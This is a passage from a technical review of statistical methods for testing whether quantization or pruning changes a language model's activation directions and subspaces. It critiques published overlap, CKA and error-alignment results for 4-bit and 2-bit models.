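With 100 prompts, the quantized direction would be closer to the original than the directions from two halves of the data are to each other, but with 1,024 prompts and the second assumption, it would be further away. Readers don't have the number of prompts, so they can't tell from the cosine which is the case.

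#### Results at 8 and 4 bits

Varshney then computed the direction in full-precision Qwen and in simulated 8-bit and 4-bit versions, using 89 prompts per class. The null for each version is the average split-half cosine over 200 random splits within that version.

| | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the full-precision direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
| Split-half null in the quantized model | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
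| Split-half null in the full-precision model | 0.9825 | 0.9825 |
| Result | No movement detected | Rotation |

The decision rule is to report a rotation if the cosine is more than two standard deviations below the quantized model's own null. At 4 bits, the standard deviation over splits was 0.0052, so the threshold is 0.9699. The measured cosine of 0.9647 is below that, so the direction rotated. At 8 bits, the cosine is well above the null.

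The null has to come from the quantized model because quantization could make the estimate noisier without moving the underlying direction. That extra noise would also lower the split-half cosine within the quantized model. At 4 bits, this cosine fell by only 0.0022, far too little to explain the result.

This evidence comes from one small model, one pair of prompt sets and simulated quantization of the weights alone. It shows that 4-bit rounding can rotate a direction by more than sampling noise does, but not how often this happens in deployed models.

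#### Why shared prompts make the test conservative

Both models process the same prompts, so their estimated directions share most of their sampling error. If the 89 harmful prompts happen to include too many about weapons, both directions shift in much the same way, and the cosine between them hardly changes. The split-half null compares estimates from different prompts, which don't share this error. An unchanged model would get a cosine of 1 on shared prompts but only about 0.98 between halves, so a test against this null would miss a real rotation that lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.985.

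Bun and colleagues describe a similar effect for eigenvectors. In their additive model, if two matrices have equally strong noise with correlation r, the overlap between their eigenvectors behaves as if the noise variance were multiplied by 1 − r. At r = 0.95, the effective noise variance is 5 percent of the actual variance.

Using 1 as the null would be wrong too. Varshney points out that quantization error differs from prompt to prompt. Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels the part of the error that is the same for every prompt, but the varying part remains and adds noise to the quantized model's estimate only. The correct null is therefore between the split-half value and 1, and its exact value depends on the size of this extra noise. The split-half rule avoids estimating this noise but misses small changes.

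### A procedure for subspaces

Varshney's formula applies to one direction computed from two labelled classes. It doesn't cover the k directions of an SVD, whose errors depend on the whole spectrum and which can swap places across the cutoff. Only the split-half procedure carries over:

1. Fix the layer, the treatment of the mean and k in advance, using the full-precision model.
2. Split the documents at random into halves 1 and 2, and use the same split for both models. Compute the principal subspace of each half in each model, which gives four subspaces.
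3. Compute the split-half overlap within each model. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many splits, such as 200, and record the mean and standard deviation.
4. Compute the overlap between the two models on the same examples. Use the subspaces from half 1 in both models, then those from half 2, and average over all splits. This keeps the number of examples equal to that in step 3, which matters because larger samples give higher overlaps.
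5. Report a change if the cross-model overlap is more than two standard deviations below the compressed model's split-half mean.

The four subspaces also allow a more sensitive comparison, between half 1 in the full-precision model and half 2 in the compressed one. These estimates have no examples in common, so their sampling errors are independent, just as they are in the split-half nulls. If compression has changed nothing, this overlap should be close to the geometric mean of the two nulls. The following invented values, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, show how to read the results:

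| Null, full precision | Null, compressed | Cross-model, same examples | Cross-model, different halves | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | No change detected |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 | The subspace has moved |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.73 | The compressed estimate is noisier, with no movement detected |

In the last row, comparing 0.78 with the full-precision null of 0.90 would have led to the wrong conclusion that the subspace had moved. The geometric mean of 0.90 and 0.60 is 0.73, which matches the overlap between different halves. An overlap slightly below the geometric mean is weak evidence of movement, because compression can make some directions less stable than others without moving them.

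Testing many layers calls for an adjustment. Gröger and colleagues show that picking the highest similarity from many pairs of layers inflates the result, and they correct for this by applying the same selection to the null. When comparing a network with its compressed version, the concern is usually the lowest score, so an analyst who reports only the layer with the lowest overlap should find the lowest split-half overlap across all layers in each split and compare the reported score with those minimums.

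#### "No change detected" and "equivalent"

A score above the threshold doesn't show that compression preserved the subspace. With few examples, the split-half null is low and widely spread, so even a large change can score above the threshold. Varshney recommends reporting "no detected movement" in such cases and doesn't claim equivalence for the 8-bit model.

Showing equivalence requires a different test. Before looking at the results, the analyst chooses a margin, the largest change that would be acceptable. The usual method is TOST (two one-sided tests), which checks whether the data rule out a change larger than the margin in either direction. At the 5 percent level, this means checking that a 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin. For a subspace, the change could be the null overlap minus the cross-model overlap, where both compare subspaces computed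 from different halves of the data. Only a loss of overlap matters here, so one of the two tests is enough.

Suppose the margin is a loss of 0.05. An interval for the loss from −0.01 to 0.03 shows equivalence within that margin. An interval from −0.04 to 0.10 shows neither equivalence nor a change, because it extends past 0.05 and includes zero. More examples would narrow this interval.

The margin should depend on what the subspace is for. At k = 50, a margin of 0.05 would allow the complete loss of two directions. That may be fine for a general description of the layer, but not for a probe that relies on one of those directions.

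## What the comparison has found in quantized language models

Zhou and colleagues studied why language models usually still work after 4-bit quantization but fail at 2 bits. They argue that 2-bit quantization causes a different kind of damage rather than more of the same, and their overlap scores at k = 50 are part of the evidence. As of October 2026, these appear to be the only published top-k overlap scores between a language model's activations and those of its quantized copy.

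### Models and prompts

The study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it. Zhou and colleagues quantized the weights using GPTQ with a group size of 128, meaning that every 128 weights share one rounding scale. GPTQ chooses its rounding using sample text, in this case 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. They mainly compare 4 bits with 2 bits, and report some results at 8 and 3 bits.

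The prompts come from Pararel, a set of facts covering 39 types of relation, such as birthplaces and capitals. For each model, the authors took the facts that the full-precision version completed correctly and split them by whether the 4-bit version did too:

| Model | Correct at full precision | Still correct at 4 bits | Wrong at 4 bits | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,777 | 5,661 | 2,116 | 27% |
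| Qwen3-8B | 4,055 | 3,558 | 497 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,294 | 3,787 | 507 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6,375 | 5,601 | 774 | 12% |

Accuracy fell to zero at 2 bits. When the 4-bit model is wrong, the correct answer usually remains among its top five candidates, whereas in the 2-bit model it drops to a rank in the thousands and the output consists of common tokens such as "the" or a full stop.

The logit lens shows where in the network a model fails to produce the correct answer. It applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would predict if it stopped there. In the 4-bit model, the correct token gains probability in the middle and late layers even on the prompts the model gets wrong, though less than at full precision. In the 2-bit model, the correct token's probability stays near zero in every layer.

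### Overlap and CKA

On the 2,116 prompts that the 4-bit Llama gets wrong, its subspace overlap with the full-precision model is above 0.8. The 2-bit model's overlap is close to zero. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the 4-bit model keeps its "core computational directions" even when it fails.

The paper reports the same pattern for the 5,661 prompts that the 4-bit model gets right. The overlap is therefore high whether or not the model answers correctly, so high overlap doesn't predict a correct answer. Comparing the two sets more closely would be risky, because SVD estimates directions more reliably from 5,661 prompts than from 2,116.

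The CKA results agree. Heatmaps show the similarity between every layer of the full-precision model and every layer of each quantized one, with matching layers on the diagonal. The diagonal is bright at 8 bits, slightly dimmer at 4 bits and missing at 2 bits, so the patterns across prompts, which CKA compares, changed drastically at 2 bits, as the directions did.

Measurements inside the MLP blocks support the same conclusion. In these models, a gate value controls how strongly each MLP neuron responds. At 2 bits, more than 30 percent of the gate values changed sign. The overlap between the most active 1 percent of neurons in each model, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, fell to about 0.1. The cosine similarity between the quantized and full-precision MLP outputs was about 0.8 at 4 bits and near zero at 2 bits.

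Zhou and colleagues repeated the overlap measurement on two broader tests for Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,066 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and all of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The accuracy figures cover both full datasets:

| | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

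At 2 bits, the overlap again fell to near zero and stayed there. At 3 and 4 bits, it dropped in the early layers, then recovered and levelled off in the deeper ones. Yet the 3-bit model lost more than four fifths of its GSM8K accuracy even though its overlap recovered. One possible reason is that the overlap was measured in a single pass over the text, while solving a GSM8K problem requires generating many tokens in a row, so small errors can build up.

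### Activation patching and repair

Activation patching tests whether the rest of a network can still use a correct signal. Zhou and colleagues ran the quantized model on a prompt, replaced its activation at one layer and one token with the full-precision activation, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. At 4 bits, patching the last token of the subject in early layers clearly raised that probability, so the later 4-bit layers could still turn a correct signal into the right answer. At 2 bits, patching the subject had almost no effect.

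Another experiment set individual activations to zero and recorded how far the correct answer's probability fell. The 4-bit model depended on the same token and layers as the full-precision model. The 2-bit model showed no clear pattern.

Quantizing the network progressively from the first layer onward showed where the 4-bit errors began. Llama and Mistral lost most of their accuracy once the first few layers were quantized, while Qwen and Gemma declined steadily throughout. This led to a two-step repair. The first step keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. In Llama and Mistral, these are the weights in the first two layers, which are stored at 8 bits, raising the average to 4.25 bits per weight. In Qwen and Gemma, they are the weights with unusually heavy-tailed distributions, and the average is 4.1 bits. The second step finds the layer whose logit-lens prediction is most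 confident and multiplies its output scores by a factor α.

| Model | 4-bit baseline | Sensitive weights protected | Amplification added | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 67.9% | 75.2% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 66.9% | 81.3% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 40.2% | 79.9% | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 33.9% | 64.1% | 2 |

These gains look larger than they are. The baseline is zero only because the test includes only prompts that this particular 4-bit model got wrong, and any other 4-bit version would get some of them right. AWQ, for example, answered 28.2 percent of the Llama prompts correctly without any repair. The 75.2 percent is still a large improvement over that fairer baseline. The paper doesn't report how the repaired models did on prompts that the 4-bit models had already answered correctly, so the net gain is unknown. It also doesn't explain how α was chosen. If it was tuned on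 these same prompts, the final accuracies are too high.

At 2 bits, neither this kind of protection nor EoRA, a method that adds a small correction to the quantized weights, restored the model. The authors also quantized only the first few layers of Llama to 2 bits and left the rest at full precision:

| Layers at 2 bits | Accuracy on prompts the 4-bit model gets right | Accuracy on prompts the 4-bit model gets wrong |
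|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First layer | 65.5% | 15.0% |
| First 2 | 41.7% | 5.3% |
| First 3 | 24.7% | 2.5% |
| First 4 | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| First 6 | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Zhou and colleagues describe this damage as "instantaneous and irreversible". The results support "irreversible", since the 26 full-precision layers after the first six can't recover the answers. "Instantaneous" is harder to defend, because the model still completes two thirds of the easier prompts with one layer at 2 bits, and accuracy then falls step by step.

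The paper calls the 4-bit failure "signal degradation", in which the network's computations still work but accumulated error makes their results less precise. It calls the 2-bit failure "computation collapse", in which components stop working and the signal disappears in the early layers. Neither mode is strictly tied to a particular bit width, according to the paper. The patching results are the best evidence for the distinction because they test whether the later layers still work. The overlap scores fit this account, but a gradual loss of the original directions could also produce a high score at 4 bits and a low one at 2. The paper suggests that a collapsed model needs retraining, such as fine-tuning, but does not test this.

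### Checks missing from the overlap scores

The paper does not report three checks that would make the scores easier to interpret.

The paper doesn't mention subtracting the mean. A shared mean direction would add only 0.02 to the score, so it can't explain the 4-bit score. The models could also still share their mean direction at 2 bits, even though the score there is near zero.

Without a split-half null, which compares subspaces estimated from two halves of the same model's data, we can't tell from the 4-bit score whether the subspace moved or its weaker directions became harder to estimate. The 2-bit score is similarly ambiguous. If the 2-bit model gives nearly the same activation for every prompt, the activations vary little, and most of the 50 directions found by the SVD could be noise. A high split-half overlap for the 2-bit model would mean that it uses stable new directions, and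 a low one would suggest that it has few stable directions.

The paper reports overlap only for k = 50. Plotting overlap against k would show whether the 4-bit model loses overlap in its leading directions or in weak ones near the cutoff.

The overlap scores also cover a narrow range of cases. The paper repeats several of its analyses with AWQ, including the logit lens and the MLP measurements, but not the subspace comparison. It also doesn't give separate scores for Qwen, Mistral or Gemma, which appear mainly in the experiments on sensitivity and repair.

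### Similar measurements elsewhere

*AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in ResNet18, an image network, using the same overlap score on the leading directions of activations. It compares different points in one training run that alternates between a sparse network and a full one, so the scores also reflect what the network learned between those points.

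*On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings (2019)* is an earlier comparison of subspaces before and after quantization. It computed an "eigenspace overlap score" between original and quantized tables of word vectors at 1 to 16 bits. The score rapidly approached 1 as the number of bits rose. Unlike a language model, however, a table of word vectors has no successive layers through which errors can build up.

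*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable (2025)* recomputed the SVD for quantized vision-language models and compared how the energy was spread over the ranked directions. Two models can have identical energy shares along different directions, so this comparison doesn't measure how much their subspaces overlap.

### What error alignment measures

Zhou and colleagues also took the SVD of the error matrix, E = A_q − A_fp, and measured the overlap between its first 50 right singular directions and those of the full-precision model. This error alignment was about 0.8 at 2 bits and 0.3 at 4 bits. They concluded that the 2-bit error "directly interferes with the model's primary features", while the 4-bit error resembles random noise.

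The 4-bit score of 0.3 is about 25 times the chance level of 0.012 for k = 50 in 4,096 dimensions, which is too high for noise with no preferred direction. The same score would result if 15 of the 50 error directions lay inside the original subspace and the rest lay outside it. A direct test would add random noise of the same size as the quantization error to the full-precision model and compare the effects, as *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove (2026)* does for activation quantization.

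#### Why unrelated activations can give a high score

The 2-bit result has a different problem. The error matrix contains the original activations with a minus sign, so it can align with them even if the compressed model's activations have nothing to do with the original. Multiplying out E^T E gives

E^T E = A_fp^T A_fp + A_q^T A_q − A_fp^T A_q − A_q^T A_fp.

If the two models' activations are uncorrelated across the examples, the last two terms are zero. The error's energy along any direction is then the sum of the two models' energies along that direction. Four inputs and four coordinates are enough to show the consequence:

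| | Full-precision model | Compressed model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (−3, 0, 0, 0) |
| Input 2 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −2, 0, 0) |
| Input 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Input 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The full-precision model has energies of 9 and 4 along the first two axes, and the compressed model has energies of 1 and 1 along the other two. With k = 2, the activation overlap is 0. The error has energies of 9, 4, 1 and 1, so its first two directions are the original ones, and the error alignment is 1. The error along these directions is entirely signal that the compressed layer no longer produces.

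The alignment also depends on how strong the compressed activations are. Suppose we keep them on the last two axes and change only their energies:

| Compressed energies on axes 3 and 4 | Activation overlap | First two error directions | Error alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | Axes 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 6 and 1 | 0 | Axes 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| 16 and 10 | 0 | Axes 3 and 4 | 0 |

In all three cases, the compressed layer keeps none of the original directions, but the error alignment ranges from 0 to 1.

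The 2-bit Llama has an activation overlap near zero and an error alignment of 0.8, which resembles the first case. This combination is evidence against interference. If the 2-bit layer produced strong but wrong activity along the original directions, those directions would be among its own leading ones, and the activation overlap would be high. Stronger activity along other directions could push them out of its top 50, but that activity would also dominate the error and lower the error alignment. More likely, most of the error along the original directions is missing signal. The energies of the 2-bit activations along those directions would show whether this is correct, but the paper doesn't report them.

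A similar effect could raise the 4-bit score. If quantization weakened the original signal by 20 percent, E would contain −0.2 A_fp, which has the same principal directions as A_fp. The resulting alignment would reflect a weaker signal rather than anything quantization had added.

#### Two controls

As one control, the analyst centers both matrices, shuffles the examples (rows) in A_q, subtracts A_fp and recomputes the error alignment. Shuffling breaks the link between the two models' responses to each prompt but leaves each matrix's energies and principal directions unchanged. The result is the alignment that would occur if the compressed model's activations for each prompt were unrelated to the original model's activations for the same prompt.

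The other control removes a rescaled copy of the original. The factor c that brings cA_fp closest to A_q is

c = tr(A_fp^T A_q) / ‖A_fp‖_F².

The analyst then computes the alignment for A_q − cA_fp instead of A_q − A_fp, which excludes the error caused by losing or weakening the whole signal.

In the next table, the original again has energy 9 on axis 1 and 4 on axis 2, and k = 2. "Weak errors" have energy 0.1 on each of axes 3 and 4. The added errors are uncorrelated with the original activations.

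| Compressed activations | Activation overlap | Error alignment | After shuffling | After removing the rescaled original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, with energies of 1 and 1 on axes 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original at 80% strength, plus weak errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original at full strength, plus weak errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, plus errors with energies of 1 and 1 on axes 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

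Only the last row shows real interference, meaning that the error adds new activity along the original directions. It is also the only row where the alignment stays high after removing the rescaled original. Shuffling can't distinguish that row from the first two, but it shows that an alignment of 1 needs no special explanation in any of the three. In the third row, the compressed model still tracks the original on each prompt, so the two signals cancel in the subtraction and the measured alignment falls far below the shuffled one. The same may be true of the 4-bit Llama, whose alignment of 0.3 is high compared with random directions but low compared with shuffled activations.

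A single factor c isn't enough if compression weakens some directions more than others. The analyst can then use a separate factor for each of the first k directions,

c_i = u_i^T A_q v_i / s_i,

and subtract the sum of c_i s_i u_i v_i^T from A_q. Here s_i, u_i and v_i are the singular values and the left and right singular directions of the full-precision matrix.

Error alignment is also independent of the error's size, since dividing E by 100 doesn't change its directions. The error's energy relative to that of the original activations, ‖E‖_F²/‖A_fp‖_F², is therefore worth reporting, as is the share of the error's energy that falls within the original subspace, ‖E V_fp‖_F²/‖E‖_F².

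### How 4-bit error grows from layer to layer

The error at a given layer combines error from earlier layers with error that the layer itself adds. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) studied how these two parts interact. They mostly used Qwen3-32B, with its weights rounded to NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each group of 16 weights shares a scale. They ran the same text through the full-precision and quantized models. Quantization lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 percentage points.

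Something the network acquires in training must keep the final error small, because the closeness of the rounded weights to the originals does not fully explain it. Chen and colleagues tested that explanation by quantizing randomly initialized copies of the same network. The weights stayed as close to their originals as in the trained network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9955, but the final error was 5.5 times larger, or 6.7 times larger relative to the size of the activations.

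Let e be the error that a layer inherits and g the new error in the update that it adds to the residual stream. The squared length of the combined error is

|e + g|² = |e|² + |g|² + 2 e·g.

The last term is negative when the new error points at least partly opposite to the inherited one. Suppose the inherited error is e = (3, 0), with a squared length of 9. If the new error is g = (1, 2), the combined error is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. If g is instead (−1, 2), which has the same length, the combined error is (2, 2), with a squared length of 8, so the layer reduces the total error even though it adds its own.

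In the trained Qwen3-32B, this interaction cancelled 50.2 percent of the new squared error over the first 48 of the 64 layers. In the randomly initialized copies, it never exceeded 0.16 percent in any layer. The effect also appeared in models from the OLMo and Gemma families. In checkpoints from OLMo3 and Pythia, it was nearly absent at the start of training and then grew stronger.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the cancellation limits the error by changing the direction of the new error in layers 17 to 48 while keeping its length at each layer the same. The final relative error rose 2.9-fold when they made the new error perpendicular to the inherited error, and 8.4-fold when they reversed the new error wherever it had opposed the inherited error.

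Each layer's new error has two parts. One comes from using rounded weights on the correct input, and the other from the quantized layer's response to the error already in its input. The two parts were similar in size, but the response to the input error accounted for 99.9 percent of the cancellation. The part from rounding had almost no consistent direction relative to the input error, with an average cosine within 0.02 of zero in every layer.

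Rounding error therefore resembles random noise in one respect when it enters the network. But each later layer responds to it systematically, so there is little reason to expect the accumulated error to stay random. This could help explain why the 4-bit errors in Llama align so far above chance, although Chen and colleagues compared errors with one another and not with the model's principal subspace.

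#### Changes in length and angle

Chen and colleagues also separated changes in an activation's length from changes in its direction. If ρ is the quantized activation's length divided by the original's, and φ is the angle between them, then

(relative error)² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − cos φ).

The second term, the angular part, made up 88.9 to 98.7 percent of the squared relative error, depending on the layer, so quantization mostly rotates the activations and changes their lengths only slightly.

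Most small errors in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be mostly angular, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given activation. A perpendicular error with 15 percent of the activation's length, about the average final error on C4, would be 99.4 percent angular. The measured shares are slightly lower, so the large angular share isn't evidence of any special structure in the error.

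The principal subspace can stay the same even when individual activations rotate. If every activation lies in one plane and turns by 12 degrees within it, the plane is unchanged, so the overlap at k = 2 is still 1.

The rotation has little effect on the output. Just before the final step, which computes a score for every possible next token, the activation had turned by 12.5 degrees on average. But its angle to the weight vector that scores a given token changed by only 0.16 degrees on average, because most of the rotation was in directions that hardly affect any one token's score. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies (2026)* reports a similar effect in pruned models, where the final step greatly reduces the relative energy of the perpendicular part of the error. Small score changes can still matter when two tokens have similar scores, and quantization changed Qwen's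 top-ranked token at 8 to 13 percent of positions.

#### Limits of the cancellation

The cancellation has limits even at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues excluded from their main averages the positions, about 0.3 percent of the total, where the quantized activations were much longer or shorter than the originals. Including these positions lowered the average share of the error that the interaction cancelled, across models and datasets, from 50.4 to 30.4 percent.

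The study has no 2-bit results, but the Llama experiment with only its first layers at 2 bits suggests that later layers cannot cancel large errors. The 26 full-precision layers recovered only 2.5 percent of the easier prompts. Measuring the interaction between inherited and new error at 4, 3 and 2 bits in one model would test whether computation collapse begins where the cancellation fails.

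## What a high overlap leaves undetermined

Zhou and colleagues chose 50 directions "to isolate core semantics from long-tail noise", and they take an overlap above 0.8 as a sign that a 4-bit model has kept those semantics even on prompts it gets wrong. That conclusion also requires three conditions that the overlap score does not test: each input must keep its position within the subspace, the subspace must contain the information the model relies on, and later layers must still use that information in the same way.

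### The same subspace can hold different contents

Suppose half the prompts have the answer Paris and the other half Rome. The full-precision layer puts Paris on axis 1 and Rome on axis 2, and the compressed layer swaps them. A decoder built on the full-precision model answers Paris when coordinate 1 is larger and Rome when coordinate 2 is larger.

| Correct answer | Full-precision activation | Compressed activation | Decoder's answer on the compressed model |
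|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | Rome |
| Rome | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | Paris |

The decoder is always right on the original model and always wrong on the compressed one. But A^T A is the same for both, so their activation matrices have the same singular values and right singular directions. The overlap is 1 at k = 1 and k = 2, and the energy-weighted score is also 1. CKA and SVCCA don't detect the swap either, because it only reverses the signs of the centered activations.

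The decoder fails completely because each prompt has exactly one of the two answers. If the two facts were independent, the decoder would still be right half the time after a swap. For example, suppose coordinate 1 is +1 for European cities and −1 for others, coordinate 2 is +1 for capitals and −1 for other cities, and all four combinations are equally common. After a swap, a decoder for the continent reads whether the city is a capital, which is independent of the continent. If compression instead rotates the activations within the plane, the overlap at k = 2 is 1 at every angle, but the decoder is always right only up to 45 degrees. It is right half the time between 45 and 135 degrees and always wrong beyond that.

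A 50-dimensional subspace allows many more such changes, because rotations within it have 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 free parameters and an overlap of 1 at k = 50 constrains none of them. Checking the overlap at every smaller k rules out some of these rotations, but it does not rule out the Paris and Rome example.

CKA supports a somewhat stronger conclusion. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that linear CKA is a normalized average of the agreement between two models' best linear decoders over many random tasks. A high CKA is therefore evidence that similar information is available in both models, but because each decoder is fitted separately to its own model, it is not evidence that one model's decoder works on the other. The average can also be high even if the decoders disagree on individual tasks. Harvey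 and colleagues give formulas for the best and worst cases.

A high overlap score doesn't establish that the compressed model's activations contain information about the inputs. Shuffling the rows of the compressed model's activation matrix removes any systematic relation between activations and inputs but leaves the score unchanged.

### Energy and importance

The principal subspace contains the directions with the most energy, which need not be the ones that matter most to the network's output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, and its final layer used both in the same way, to make a yes-or-no decision. But the linear property accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the layer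 before, and the nonlinear one for about 5 percent. The leading principal components separated the inputs by the linear property and showed no clear trace of the nonlinear one.

Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple properties first, and properties learned first take up more variance. A nonlinear property can also have several encodings that no linear map converts into one another, which spreads the property's variance over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first described these experiments, warns that autoencoders may have the same problem because training rewards them for reconstructing high-variance features.

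*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* gives a formula for how little CKA changes when a network loses a weak component. If random noise of equal variance replaces the activity along component j, then

CKA ≈ 1 − λ_j² / Σ λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance of component i. Suppose one component holds 50 percent of the variance and ten others hold 5 percent each. Replacing one of the ten with noise lowers CKA only to about 0.991, even if that component was the only one that carried the hard property. The overlap at k = 11 stays at 1, because the noise lies along the same direction as the signal it replaced.

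The same paper tested what a high similarity score guarantees. It started with random numbers and adjusted them to be as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys' brains, then checked whether a classifier could recover task variables, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. On one dataset, the classifier did worse on the artificial data than on the real recordings even when CKA was close to 1. There was also no general threshold for a good score, since on another dataset the score at which the artificial data carried most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. Because the artificial data were optimized for high scores, these results show what can happen at a high score, not what usually happens after compression.

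CKA depends so heavily on the leading components that losing one can lower it sharply. *Geometric Stability* (2026) used artificial data with singular values proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Deleting the first component reduced CKA from 1 to 0.273. By the CKA formula, deleting every component except the first would leave CKA at about 0.96.

#### Deleting the weak directions

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much information the weak directions hold in BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and tracked how well a linear probe could tell positive from negative film reviews. With all 768 components, the probe was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

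A similarity measure counted as detecting the deletion once it gave a larger difference than it did between two BERT models trained from different random initializations.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Components left | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |

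The overlap score at k = 20 would be exactly 1 in all three rows, because none of the deletions removes any of the first 20 directions. Ding and colleagues also found a drawback to projection-weighted CCA, the most sensitive measure here. It gave larger differences between the same layer of two separately trained models than between distant layers of one model.

Quantization doesn't delete the weakest directions, but low-rank compression does. It projects activations onto a smaller set of directions, usually those with the most variance. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, compared this choice with one that also considers the gradient, which measures how strongly each part of an activation affects the model's loss. Their method, FASC, looks for the projection P that minimizes

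E‖g^T (I − P) x‖²,

where x is an activation, g is the gradient of the loss at x, and E is the average over examples. Removing activity costs little under this criterion if the loss is insensitive to it, however much variance it has. The next table gives their results for Mistral-7B when each method kept half of the directions:

| Test | Original | Highest-variance directions | FASC directions |
|---|---|---|---|
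| Grammar (BLiMP) | 84.5 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| Facts (LAMA) | 54.1 | 42.8 | 50.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.3 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Open questions (Natural Questions) | 41.2 | 32.5 | 39.1 |

Shihab and colleagues conclude that the high-variance directions mostly carry grammar, while many facts depend on lower-variance ones. The contrast between the tests is not conclusive, because BLiMP only requires choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, so small errors may change fewer answers. The comparison within the LAMA row is more convincing because both methods kept the same number of directions, but FASC recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that the variance-based choice lost. The variance-based choice reduced accuracy most on dates and numbers and least on category facts ("an X is a Y").

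These results are another reason to doubt that everything beyond the first 50 directions is noise, especially since Zhou and colleagues tested factual recall. Running the functional test for choosing k on their prompts would show how much recall those 50 directions support.

### Later layers change too

A direction in the activations affects the output only through the weights that multiply it. Suppose the next layer multiplies coordinate 1 by 0.234 and every other coordinate by 0. Rounding to 2 bits changes 0.234 to 0, as in the earlier round-to-nearest example. The compressed layer's output then no longer depends on the activations entering it, even if they are identical in both models and the overlap is 1.

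Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, pruned image models by removing the smallest weights across the whole network, then compared each pruned network with its original on 2,000 images. Similarity, measured by CKA, often stayed above 0.8 with 40 percent of the weights removed, while accuracy often fell much more steeply. The gap between similarity and accuracy was largest in vision transformers.

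This doesn't show that changes in later layers caused the loss of accuracy. CKA could also have been insensitive to damage in weak but important directions, and a fall from 1 to 0.8 may itself be a serious change. Sirikova and Chan found that CKA and accuracy were strongly correlated as pruning increased, so CKA was useful for tracking the damage, but a value above 0.8 didn't mean the network still worked well.

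Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that when two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer explains the whole difference. So for each prompt that the 4-bit Llama gets wrong, either the activations at some layer or the final layer must have changed enough to alter the answer, but the overlap score doesn't show where or how.

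### Why a compressed copy is a favourable case

Most of these counterexamples are much less plausible for a compressed copy than for two networks trained separately. A quantized model starts with the original's coordinates, and rounding to the nearest value moves each weight by at most half a quantization step. Paris and Rome could swap axes only if many weights changed in a coordinated way, which ordinary rounding is very unlikely to cause.

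The errors measured at 4 bits are also too small for strong directions to have been swapped. In Chen and colleagues' 4-bit Qwen3-32B, the final activations turned by 12.5 degrees on average, with an error of about 15 percent of their length. Moving an activation from one axis to another turns it by 90 degrees. In the Paris and Rome example, the error is √13, or about 3.6, which is greater than the length of either activation.

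Theoretical work also supports this view. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that similar representations don't guarantee similar functions, or vice versa, but that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task. Rounding is a kind of weight noise, so a language model that still works at 4 bits may be constrained in the same way, although the paper studied far simpler networks.

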